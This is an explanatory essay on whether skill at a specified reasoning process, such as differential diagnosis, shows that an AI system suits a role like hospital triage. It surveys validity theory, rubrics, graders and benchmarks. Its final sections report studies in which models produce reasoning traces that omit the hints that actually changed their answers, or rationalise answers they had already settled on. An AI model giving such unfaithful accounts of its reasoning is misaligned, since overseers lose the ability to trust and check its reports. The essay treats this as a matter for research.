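# Competence at a Specified Reasoning Process as Evidence of an AI System's General Suitability for a Role

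## What is inferred when a system is judged by its reasoning

An evaluator can judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by whether its answers are right or by how well it carries out a specified reasoning process. For example, a hospital might have a language model that is good at differential diagnosis. Given a patient's symptoms and history, the model lists and ranks the conditions that could explain them, and names the findings that would distinguish those conditions. The hospital is deciding whether the model should run triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Diagnosis is part of triage, since a patient with a suspected heart attack should be seen sooner. But triage also involves a good deal that differential diagnosis does not, and the hospital has not tested the model on those other tasks.

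A *specified reasoning process* is a way of reaching conclusions, such as building a differential diagnosis, that someone has written down in enough detail for an evaluator to score how well a system follows it. *Process competence* is the ability to carry out such a process reliably across the cases its designers intend it for. A *role* is a standing set of tasks, conditions and responsibilities. Running triage, for example, goes on all night and includes rechecking people in the waiting room and knowing when to fetch a doctor. *General suitability* means being good and dependable enough, across everything the role involves, to hold it. The hospital cannot observe general suitability before it installs the model, so it measures a *proxy*, something easier to measure. The *criterion* is the measure of actual performance in the role that would be used to check the proxy. For triage, it might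 be the share of patients whose assigned urgency matched the care they turned out to need.

Suppose a model assigns a man with chest pain to the second most urgent category. Evidence about outputs comes from comparing that category with what later happened to him. Evidence about process comes from checking how the model reached it, including whether it considered a tear in the aorta as well as a heart attack, and whether it changed its ranking when the heart tracing came back normal. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) defines reasoning in a way that makes this difference exact. At each step t, a reasoner has beliefs B, evidence E and a set of rules, and it forms new beliefs by applying a rule r to its previous beliefs and the current evidence, so that Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ). In the example, B₀ is the first list of possible causes, E₁ is the heart tracing, and B₁ is the re-ranked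 list. An output test checks only the final belief, while a process test checks the transitions. The evaluator still sees those transitions only through text the model has produced, which is one reason process evidence needs as much scrutiny as any other kind.

### Why evaluators want evidence about process

In many roles, results arrive late, concern rare events, or remain in dispute. A missed aortic tear may be discovered days later at another hospital. The conditions that are most important to catch in triage are uncommon, so a month of arrivals may include very few, and doctors who review a case afterwards can disagree about which triage category was right. But reviewers can inspect a written differential diagnosis for every patient from the first day.

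A system can also reach a right answer by luck or recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning from two weaker abilities that can yield the same answers. The first is memorization, the near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen before. For example, a question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition can answer without reasoning. The second is comprehension, here meaning learned association between words. Asked where Sammy might go to find people, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words are associated with each other. Training can turn a question of reasoning into one of association. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth,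 but one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by association. Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner on the surface but lacks valid reasoning inside, and they conclude that accurate answers are not enough to show that reasoning took place.

The hospital cares how the model reasons because its test does not cover every patient. If the model reaches its answers by working through alternatives, it has some chance of handling a combination of symptoms that the test left out. If it recalls published cases, its accuracy on those cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Nwadike and colleagues add that process evidence lets people find the fault when something goes wrong, and that one incorrect intermediate step can compromise what a system does later, even when the final answer is correct. For example, a triage model might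 assign the right urgency but wrongly record that the patient takes no blood thinners, leaving the next doctor with a false record.

### The case for judging by outputs

The opposing view is that a reasoning process matters only for the outputs it produces. If two models sorted every patient identically, the patients would fare the same, and the hospital would have no medical reason to prefer the model with the tidier differential diagnoses. Scoring the process may even do harm, by rewarding models for reasoning like a textbook rather than for using a method that works better.

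Much of machine learning was built on this view, and for respectable reasons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to disappointment with early AI research. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers repeatedly failed to deliver on promises of that scale, and officials at DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for much of the work, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework. Researchers worked on a concrete problem with shared data, and the agency judged their programs on data it had held back, so nobody had to settle whether a program reasoned properly. The approach has since had large successes, including protein structure models that far outperformed earlier methods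 on a long-running prediction challenge. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize for those models in 2024.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also set out when such a test score is enough on its own. The average error on a test estimates the expected error on new cases if the test data are independent of the model (it did not train on them), the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. Where the conditions hold, the hospital needs no theory of how the model works. A new disease or a different patient population violates the second condition. An argument from past outputs then needs some further assumption, and an obvious candidate is that the model uses a sound method.

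The two sides disagree less about principle than about coverage, meaning how much of what the role will involve has already appeared among the cases with known results. Where coverage is good, evidence from outputs should carry more weight. Lawrence and Maasch, who argue for judging by process, accept that some real uses may need only an imitation of reasoning. Process evidence has more to contribute when coverage is poor, but a process score is itself an average over test cases, so it depends on the same three conditions.

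### The chain from score to decision

Between the model's score and a decision to let it run triage lie six separate inferences.

1. **From the score to competence.** The model did well on a set of written cases, and the hospital infers that it builds sound differentials reliably on cases of that sort. This fails if the graders rewarded length, or if the model had seen the cases in training.
2. **From competence to the real process.** The hospital takes the written differential to be the reasoning that led to the answer. A model may instead settle on an answer and write the list to fit, as researchers have observed in some experiments.
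3. **From the real process to good results.** The differential may be sound and the urgency category still wrong, a possibility that clinical studies can test directly.
4. **From good results on one task to good results on others.** Working out what is wrong with one patient differs from ranking thirty who compete for four beds.
5. **From tasks to the whole role.** The model may handle each task well when a nurse presents it, and never notice unprompted that someone in the waiting room has gone grey.
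6. **From suitability to the decision.** A suitable model can still be the wrong choice if the present nurses do better, or if its rare errors cost too much.

If the hospital has only the score, its conclusion depends on all six steps. The probability that all six hold cannot exceed that of the least certain step, and it is usually lower. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, all six hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Better evidence for a strong step helps little while a weak one remains. Success at one step also does not guarantee success at the next, as the third step shows. For Lawrence and Maasch, reasoning is valid if it exactly applies the rules the reasoner has selected, whether or not it reaches the goal. A model could therefore reason validly while applying an outdated chest-pain rule.

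The fifth step is easy to overlook because standard tests measure so little of it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an audit of sixteen benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models. The audit checked, among other things, whether each benchmark examined a user's ability to steer the model's process and the help a user gets in verifying the answer. Fifteen of the sixteen scored zero on steering, and all sixteen scored zero on verification. Benchmarks that rely on chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, got no credit for it because users cannot steer that text and the benchmarks do not evaluate whether it helps users check the answer. A triage nurse with two minutes per patient needs reasoning she can check in that time, and a high score for the reasoning does not show whether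 she can.

If one step in the inference fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion that the model is suitable. This does not show that the model is unsuitable, and the hospital may have other grounds for using it. For example, a supervised trial in the department, in which staff compare the model's categories with what happened to the patients, can test the later steps without assuming anything about the written reasoning.

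### Validity as an argument

Psychologists and educational testers have long had to justify such conclusions about people, and their terms apply here too. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. *Criterion validity* is the degree to which its scores agree with the criterion. A test can have one without much of the other. The hospital's cases might measure diagnostic reasoning very well but predict triage performance badly, while a crude measure such as reading speed might predict triage performance without measuring reasoning at all.

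AI research has been uneven in checking either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Of the articles presenting them, 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity and 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A test can also mislead without anyone having made a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics examination that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success there does not predict how it handles awkward ones. Published diagnostic cases may have a similar bias, since an editor tends to choose a case that has a satisfying answer.

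The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument whose steps each need testing. On his account, validity is a property of how someone interprets or uses a score, so a test can support one interpretation and fail to support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the argument as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M together with assumptions A implies an inference I. The main task is to justify the assumptions. Their procedure, adapted from educational testing, is to state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The hospital might begin with "this model can run triage" and end with a narrower claim it can defend, such as "this model lists the dangerous alternatives for adults with chest pain when a nurse has entered a full history".

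*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences in a validity argument. *Scoring* turns an observation into a score, *generalisation* takes the score to reflect performance across the test setting, *extrapolation* extends it to performance in the real world, and *implications* covers the decision. The first two correspond roughly to the hospital's step from score to competence, and the last to its decision. Extrapolation covers nearly everything in between, which is a reason to divide it more finely when judging a machine. Examiners have long experience of how medical students who reason well in examinations behave on a ward, but much less comparable experience with language models.

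In a chapter of *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), edited by Ercikan and Pellegrino, Kane and Robert Mislevy place interpretations of process scores on a continuum. At one end, a score is interpreted using an explicit model of how people perform a narrow family of tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers and carrying. At the other end, it is interpreted as a measure of a trait, a general ability such as quantitative reasoning, which people use across many tasks and for which no single process model exists. The trait interpretation is likely to need more varied evidence because the tasks are more varied. The hospital's test sits near the narrow end. "Reasons well clinically" describes a trait, so inferring it from the test score is a different claim that needs new evidence.

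### Evidence from response processes

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, lists five sources of validity evidence in its 2014 edition: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Response processes are the strategies and steps test-takers use to arrive at their answers. Researchers study them by asking people to think aloud, tracking their eye movements, or recording response times.

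Kane and Mislevy describe a study of this kind in architecture. Irvin Katz and colleagues proposed a set of skills that their design problems should require, then coded what a sample of candidates said while thinking aloud. They found that 71 per cent of the verbalizations fitted those skills, which supports the claim that the test engages the intended process. The team also compared students, interns and practising architects, who differed in understanding and solving the problems but not in checking the work. The lack of a difference in checking counts against using that score to pick out experienced architects, and an overall mark would have hidden it.

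Such studies are rare. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, cite a review in which only 1.8 per cent of papers on validity had examined test takers' response processes. They consider this evidence critical when the case for using a test assumes that performance reflects particular mental operations. They also require evidence that judges score in a way that fits the intended meaning of the score. Both conditions apply to the hospital, which is relying on the model's process and on the graders who marked it. Ercikan and Pellegrino add that this evidence and other kinds of validity evidence cannot replace each other. Even with a perfect record of the model's reasoning, the hospital would not know whether good reasoning correlates with good triage.

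A language model's written reasoning resembles a think-aloud record and takes little effort to collect, but whether it can be treated as one is an empirical question. Outsiders often struggle to answer it because they seldom have access to the internals of commercial models. The testing profession has faced a version of this problem. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Testing Standards* page notes a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate complex applications such as automated essay scoring.

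### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the actual use of that language, which is subject to memory limits, distraction and error. The distinction bears on all of these inferences. The sentence "the rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped" follows the rules of English, but most listeners get lost in it. They do so because their memory is limited, so their failure does not show that they lack the rule for relative clauses.

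The same gap can make a test understate what a model is able to do. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks require a specific output format that can be hard for models to produce, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. Developers sometimes defend a disappointing result on these grounds, sometimes rightly. But a hospital has less reason to accept this defence than a linguist does, because its patients are exposed to the model's slips. Chomsky could set slips aside because he wanted to describe what speakers know. Process competence in the sense that matters for a role therefore includes reliability, which Chomsky's notion leaves out, so a model that reasons perfectly on only four patients in five does not have that competence.

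An evaluator observes only performance. From the model's performance on a test, the hospital infers an underlying ability, and from that ability it infers how the model will perform amid half-finished notes and interruptions. It can rely less on the second inference by testing the model on the hospital's own triage records, with the abbreviations and gaps left in.

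## Specifying a reasoning process and scoring it

Before the hospital can score a model's differential diagnoses, someone has to write down what makes a differential diagnosis good. This standard is usually a set of formal rules, a professional protocol, an expert rubric or the answers of an expert panel. These standards differ most in how a model scores when it reasons well in a way their authors did not expect.

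### Formal rules and protocols

Logic and probability supply the strictest specifications. In a deductive system, a reasoner starts from a set of premises and may add a statement only if an inference rule produces it from statements already there. Bayes' rule plays the same part for degrees of belief. If θ is a hypothesis and D the data, the new probability of the hypothesis is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

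Suppose that 1 per cent of patients with chest pain have a torn aorta, and that a certain finding appears in 80 per cent of those patients and 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the finding raises the probability of a tear from 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. A model that gets 30 per cent from the same figures has broken the rule, whether or not the patient has a tear.

Formal rules determine which steps are allowed, but not which premises to start from or which allowed step to take next. A model that began with a probability of 10 per cent would reach 47 per cent by the same arithmetic, and its reasoning would be just as valid. Lawrence and Maasch use the term *soundness* only for valid reasoning from true premises. On their account, even a system that chose among the permitted rules at random would reason validly. Any sequence of permitted steps therefore meets a formal specification,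 even if it is new or pointless, but a good argument that cannot be expressed in the formal language does not.

A professional protocol is less strict about inference and more strict about the order of steps. A chest-pain protocol might require staff to record a heart tracing within ten minutes, take certain blood tests, and move anyone above a threshold to a monitored bed. Graders can usually agree on whether a model followed it. But the protocol doesn't settle whether it suits a particular patient or when a clinician should depart from it. Valid alternatives also count as deviations unless the protocol provides for them. For example, a model would lose the mark for skipping a blood test because the notes already contain that morning's result.

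### Rubrics and panels

A *rubric* is a list of scored criteria that a grader applies to a piece of reasoning. *ReasModel* (2026), a paper on mathematical modelling, gives each problem its own requirements, with weights that add up to 100. The hospital could do the same for each case, with perhaps 20 points for naming an aortic tear and 15 for naming a finding that would distinguish it from a heart attack. The model can still choose the order and wording of its reasoning, because such a rubric sets only the criteria and their weights.

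How a rubric treats an unexpected approach depends on how it is written. *ReasModel* makes some criteria conditional, so that a report using one accepted method loses no marks for omitting another. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) proposes separate paths for alternative answers, and proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision so that one mistake is not penalized repeatedly. These methods help only with alternatives the rubric's writers anticipated. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) combines a fixed rubric, which checks for the standard steps, with a flexible one that credits uncommon valid approaches. Taking the higher of the two marks brought the scores closer to those of human graders.

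Faults in a rubric are hard to see until several different attempts are side by side. *RubricCraft* (2026) sorts these faults into unfairness, incompleteness, failure to discriminate between attempts, and criteria that a grader cannot check. In its example, three attempts at a spreadsheet task all produce the right totals. One uses live formulas and another pastes in fixed values, which will be wrong as soon as the data change. The two tie because no criterion covers the difference. The rubric also has a criterion that leaves unclear whether restyling a header counts as modifying a sheet, so the verdict depends on who is grading.

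Some writers doubt that better drafting can solve the problem. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that any rubric with a finite number of dimensions omits part of what it is meant to measure, because work can be good in ways nobody listed. This is also true of triage, though the omissions there may be small enough to tolerate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study of expert legal tasks in which comparing answers in pairs worked substantially better than scoring each against a rubric.

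An expert panel can instead supply the answers. In script concordance tests, for example, a response earns more credit the more panel members chose it. The panel's answers determine what earns credit but don't specify how a candidate should reason, and a sound answer that no panel member gave earns nothing. Results also depend on how the evaluator combines the panel's views. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a model grader that agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent of the time.

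### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the 445 benchmarks in their review defined the ability they were meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, meaning the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5 per cent of benchmarks.

A benchmark's tasks may not cover everything in its definition of an ability. The reviewers recorded 253 benchmarks meant to test only part of what they defined and 196 meant to test all of it. Authors described the ability as a composite of several others in 61.2 per cent of cases. At least 27 per cent of benchmarks drew some of their tasks from whatever data were easy to obtain. The reviewers found authors' claims consistent with the scope of their definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, so the definitions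 and the choice of tasks are a bigger problem than open overclaiming. These counts are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K problem set a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes a further check from psychology. If two teams independently build good tests of the same ability, the scores should correlate strongly. A hospital could apply this check by asking a second group of doctors to write its own test of differential diagnosis and comparing the scores.

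### Human graders

In human rubric grading, two or more people read the same reasoning, mark each criterion without seeing each other's marks, and then compare results. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two doctors read 100 differentials and each flags ten for omitting a dangerous condition, but only five of the flags coincide. They agree on 90 cases, mainly because both left 85 unflagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

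κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44.

Clinicians often agree only moderately when they judge open-ended work. In three experiments reported in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), the median agreement between clinicians' rankings of the same AI-written notes was 0.38 to 0.43 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two clinicians put 70 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They disagreed partly because most of the notes were similarly good. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions, traces many of the hard cases to answers that are broadly plausible but leave something implicit, such as the threshold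 for going to an emergency department. A triage model's reasoning will often be plausible but leave similar things implicit.

### Step-by-step labels

A single mark for an argument does not show where it went wrong, so some evaluators label every step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses human step labels on very difficult mathematics to test automated graders on three tasks: judging whether each step is correct, judging whether the whole response is correct, and locating the first error. Judging the whole response is the most lenient task, because a grader that places the error in step 5 when a person found it in step 3 is still right that the response is wrong.

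The first error deserves its own measure because of what it does to later steps. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe a recurring pattern in which a model makes a wrong decision early on and then continues coherently, reinforcing the mistake. They sketch it with the equation

eₜ₊₁ = Jₜeₜ + εₜ,

where eₜ is the distance between the model's position and the correct one, Jₜ describes how the next step stretches or shrinks that distance, and εₜ is new error. If each step multiplies an error by 1.2 and adds nothing new, it is about two and a half times as large after five steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.8, only a third remains. The equation is an analogy, as they acknowledge, since a chain of written reasoning has no such measurable position.

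Anyone who averages step labels has to choose between grading each step on whether it follows from the previous ones and grading it on whether it is true. Suppose a model misreads a blood result in the second of ten steps and reasons correctly from the misreading. If the grader checks whether each step follows, the model scores nine out of ten, although its conclusion may be useless. If the grader checks whether each statement is true, the model may score one out of ten for a single mistake.

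### Model graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model apply the rubric. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used model graders and 13.0 per cent used human ratings. Exact answer matching, which 81.3 per cent used at least in part, avoids the need for a grader but can't be used to score a line of argument.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that model graders agreed with experts between 66 and 96 per cent of the time across 13 healthcare studies, with a median of 83 per cent. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.37 per cent agreement over 3,864 rubric items, but all the answers came from one model, and a grader may do worse on another model's style. Averages can also hide criteria on which a grader does poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five model graders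 reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking each criterion separately. In *MedRealMM* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between physicians and one grader was 0.920 on criteria describing faults and 0.768 on criteria describing merits, probably because the physicians gave credit more readily.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common mistakes. A grader may treat fragmentary evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or it may demand something the rubric does not require, such as particular wording. The mistakes of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding. The comparison cited in *AI Consilium* found that pooling such graders' votes helped little, even though one might expect a vote to cancel most errors that overlap so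 rarely. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without reference to human labels made model graders agree more with one another but not with people, so consistency among graders is weak evidence that they are right.

### Formal checkers

A program can grade a reasoning process that consists of formal rules. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a person or model writes out every step of a proof, and a small core program checks each one. If the program accepts the proof, every step is valid and the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of who wrote it.

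A proof checker verifies the steps in a proof, but not how the model found them. A model that planned the argument from the start can produce the same file as one that tried ten thousand variants and kept the one that passed. The checker also does not establish that the formal statement captures what the mathematician wanted to prove. How the model found the proof hardly matters if the role consists of supplying proofs of agreed statements. It matters more if the role includes deciding which conjectures are worth a year's work, because a successful proof gives little information about the judgement behind the search.

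### Agent logs

An *agent* is a model that works through a series of actions, such as running searches or code, and software can log each action with its result. An advantage of a log over the agent's written explanation is that it can show that the agent opened a laboratory report, for example, without relying on the agent's word. Somebody still has to interpret the log. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled 60 logs of failed runs using 17 categories of error. They agreed on 86.8 per cent of decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.472. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 75 per cent.

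### A rubric for philosophical argument

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, apply a rubric to questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They assume that people can judge an argument about such a question more easily than the answer itself. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some.

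Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions:

- **Centrality** is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness** is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- **Clarity** is how precisely a careful reader can establish what it means.
- **Dead weight** is the proportion that contributes nothing to the argument.

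They also record whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and give an overall score. To illustrate centrality, suppose someone argues for Z, holding that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. The probability of Z is then 75 per cent. Refuting X would lower it to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack half succeeds, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives about 0.17, an estimate of how much of the position the attack refutes. Raters often disagreed over how to divide a critique's merit between centrality and strength, so the scoring uses only the product.

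The rubric describes the qualities of a good objection rather than listing expected objections, so an unforeseen one can earn full marks. One position in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique's objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. It received 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

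Cooper and colleagues score a model as a judge of arguments by comparing its ranking of critiques with a human rater's. They use every pair in which the rater gave two critiques of the same position different overall scores. The loss for a pair is zero if the model ranks the critiques in the same order as the rater, the difference between the two human scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it ties them. The *weighted pairwise ranking error* is calculated by averaging these losses over the pairs for each position, then averaging the results over positions.

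| Critique | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, the model reverses A and B, which adds a penalty of 0.4, and orders the other two pairs correctly. The error for the position is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If the human scores for A and B had been 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty would have been only 0.02, which is reasonable because so small a difference may be noise. The measure also ignores whether a model's scores are high or low overall. Under a squared-error measure, only a few leading models did better than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average score.

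A different loss measures agreement between people. It averages the gaps between two raters' scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings on the critiques both rated, while GPT-5, the best model tested, had 0.208. In a separate exercise on 52 critiques, raters spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, under instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Their average distance from the final consensus ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views of its conclusion, which supports the premise of the project. But they were a small group of collaborators, and other philosophers might share fewer of their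 intuitions.

A more serious weakness is that a critique's style correlates with its strength. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the team are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well by noticing these differences without following the arguments. They hid each critique's source from raters, but it was often obvious anyway.

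The models' scores broadly followed their general capability. GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.080 and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, compared with 0.146 for the older GPT-4o and 0.173 for random scores. More capable models may be better judges of argument. The dataset may also mostly measure what general benchmarks already measure, in which case it would add little to a decision about which model to use for philosophical work. Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, usually made little difference. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, with margins of error of about 0.02. The team's best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not generalise to conceptual questions.

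### A symbolic engine for defeasible reasoning

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) also tests the weighing of arguments, but without a human rater. It tests *defeasible* reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a previously justified conclusion. For example, a doctor who suspects a heart attack from the pattern of pain may drop that suspicion when test results arrive. ArgGYM represents such situations in ASPIC+, a formal system with premises, inference rules and preferences among them. One argument can attack the premise or conclusion of another, or the step between them, and the preferences help decide which attacks succeed. A symbolic engine then computes which claims stand.

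The benchmark has 1,440 problems across twelve tasks. In some, the model analyses an argument, for example by finding why a claim fails. In others, it must change the situation, perhaps by adding an argument that defeats a given claim. The engine checks answers to these constructive tasks by carrying them out, so an answer the designers didn't think of can pass if it produces the required state. In two counter-argument tasks, however, the engine rejects answers more than twice as long as the shortest known one. To check the engine, the team ran a separately written one on the same theories, and no model's overall score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

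Exact grading shows a gap between partly and fully correct answers that a rater could easily miss. On the task of diagnosing why a claim fails, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, earned 93.6 per cent in partial credit but solved only 57.5 per cent of problems completely. Formatting explains almost none of this gap, since only six of the 11,671 failed analysis answers checked were correct but in the wrong layout. Extended thinking generally helped here, unlike in the conceptual-arguments dataset. It raised the share of problems that Google's Gemma 4 31B solved from 14.4 to 27.3 per cent.

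The drawback of this precision is that nearly all the problems are symbolic. ArgGYM supplies the premises, rules and preferences, whereas much of the difficulty in philosophy or medicine lies in deciding what they are. The correlation check from psychology gave mixed results. Across twelve model configurations, ArgGYM scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with one existing test of defeasible reasoning, 0.70 with another and −0.38 with a third. Tests of "defeasible reasoning" evidently do not all measure the same ability.

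### Scoring how agents use evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark for scoring agents that answer questions by searching for information. Three experts labelled 190 logs containing more than 1,800 steps. Over three rounds they reduced twelve categories to eight, dropping or merging those on which their agreement (kappa) was below 0.5, and reached an overall kappa of 0.811. This made the labels reliable but may have left some hard-to-label behaviour unmeasured. A model grader then labelled 28,493 further logs; its kappa with the experts was 0.731.

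SeekBench's main score is *groundedness*, the share of an agent's reasoning steps whose factual content is supported by the evidence it retrieved. SeekBench also scores *recovery*, how soon an agent obtains good evidence after poor results, and *calibration*, whether it answers when its evidence is good and holds back otherwise. The recovery score depends partly on the final answer as well as the process, because a correct answer counts as recovery even if the evidence never improved.

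Better answers did not always come with better use of evidence. The highest groundedness score, only 0.27, went to an ordinary model that had seen a few worked examples. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, scored lower on groundedness, although several gave better answers. The trained agents were better calibrated, however. They answered without ever having good evidence in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 63.1 per cent for the untrained base model. A hospital that looked only at answers would miss both differences. All the agents scored worst for groundedness on planning steps, but some of that weakness may come from the measure, because a plan written before the first search has no retrieved evidence to draw on.

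### How scoring errors carry forward

Testing more cases reduces the effect of random grading errors, but if the errors favour particular models, it only makes the wrong result look more precise. Suppose model A meets 70 per cent of the hospital's criteria and model B meets 60 per cent. The grader passes 95 per cent of the criteria that either model meets. It also wrongly passes 20 per cent of those that A fails and 40 per cent of those that B fails, because B writes more fluently. A then scores 72.5 per cent and B scores 73 per cent, so the hospital prefers the worse reasoner. This can happen even if nobody has trained B to score well with this grader.

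An error in the specification is harder to notice, because graders may all apply it faithfully and agree perfectly with each other. If the rubric has no criterion for checking medication, a model that wrongly records that a patient takes no blood thinners can still earn full marks. The error also affects any study that uses the score as a measure of reasoning. If the rubric omits the part of the reasoning that matters for triage, the scores may fail to predict how well models sort patients, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that good reasoning makes little difference.

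## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

Even a perfect grader scores only the text of a differential diagnosis. Suppose a nurse's note about a man with chest pain ends with the guess "probably muscular, category 4", and the model assigns category 4. In its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, the model notes that the pain began after he lifted a heavy box and gets worse when he twists, and that his heart tracing is normal. Those findings support the conclusion, so the trace would score well on a rubric. But the model might have chosen category 4 whatever it had written, in which case the trace did not cause the answer. And if it would have chosen category 2 without the nurse's guess, the trace omits the guess that changed its answer.

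A trace can also cause the answer without reporting the real reasons for it. For example, the patient's sex might influence which conditions the model lists first, and that list might then determine the category, even though the trace never gives sex as a reason. *Faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer, depends on both causation and reporting. Scoring the steps doesn't test either, so researchers change the prompt or the trace and check whether and how the answer changes.

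### Planting a hint

The best-known experiment tests whether a model's trace reports what influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023, with hints such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and found that the hints changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent.

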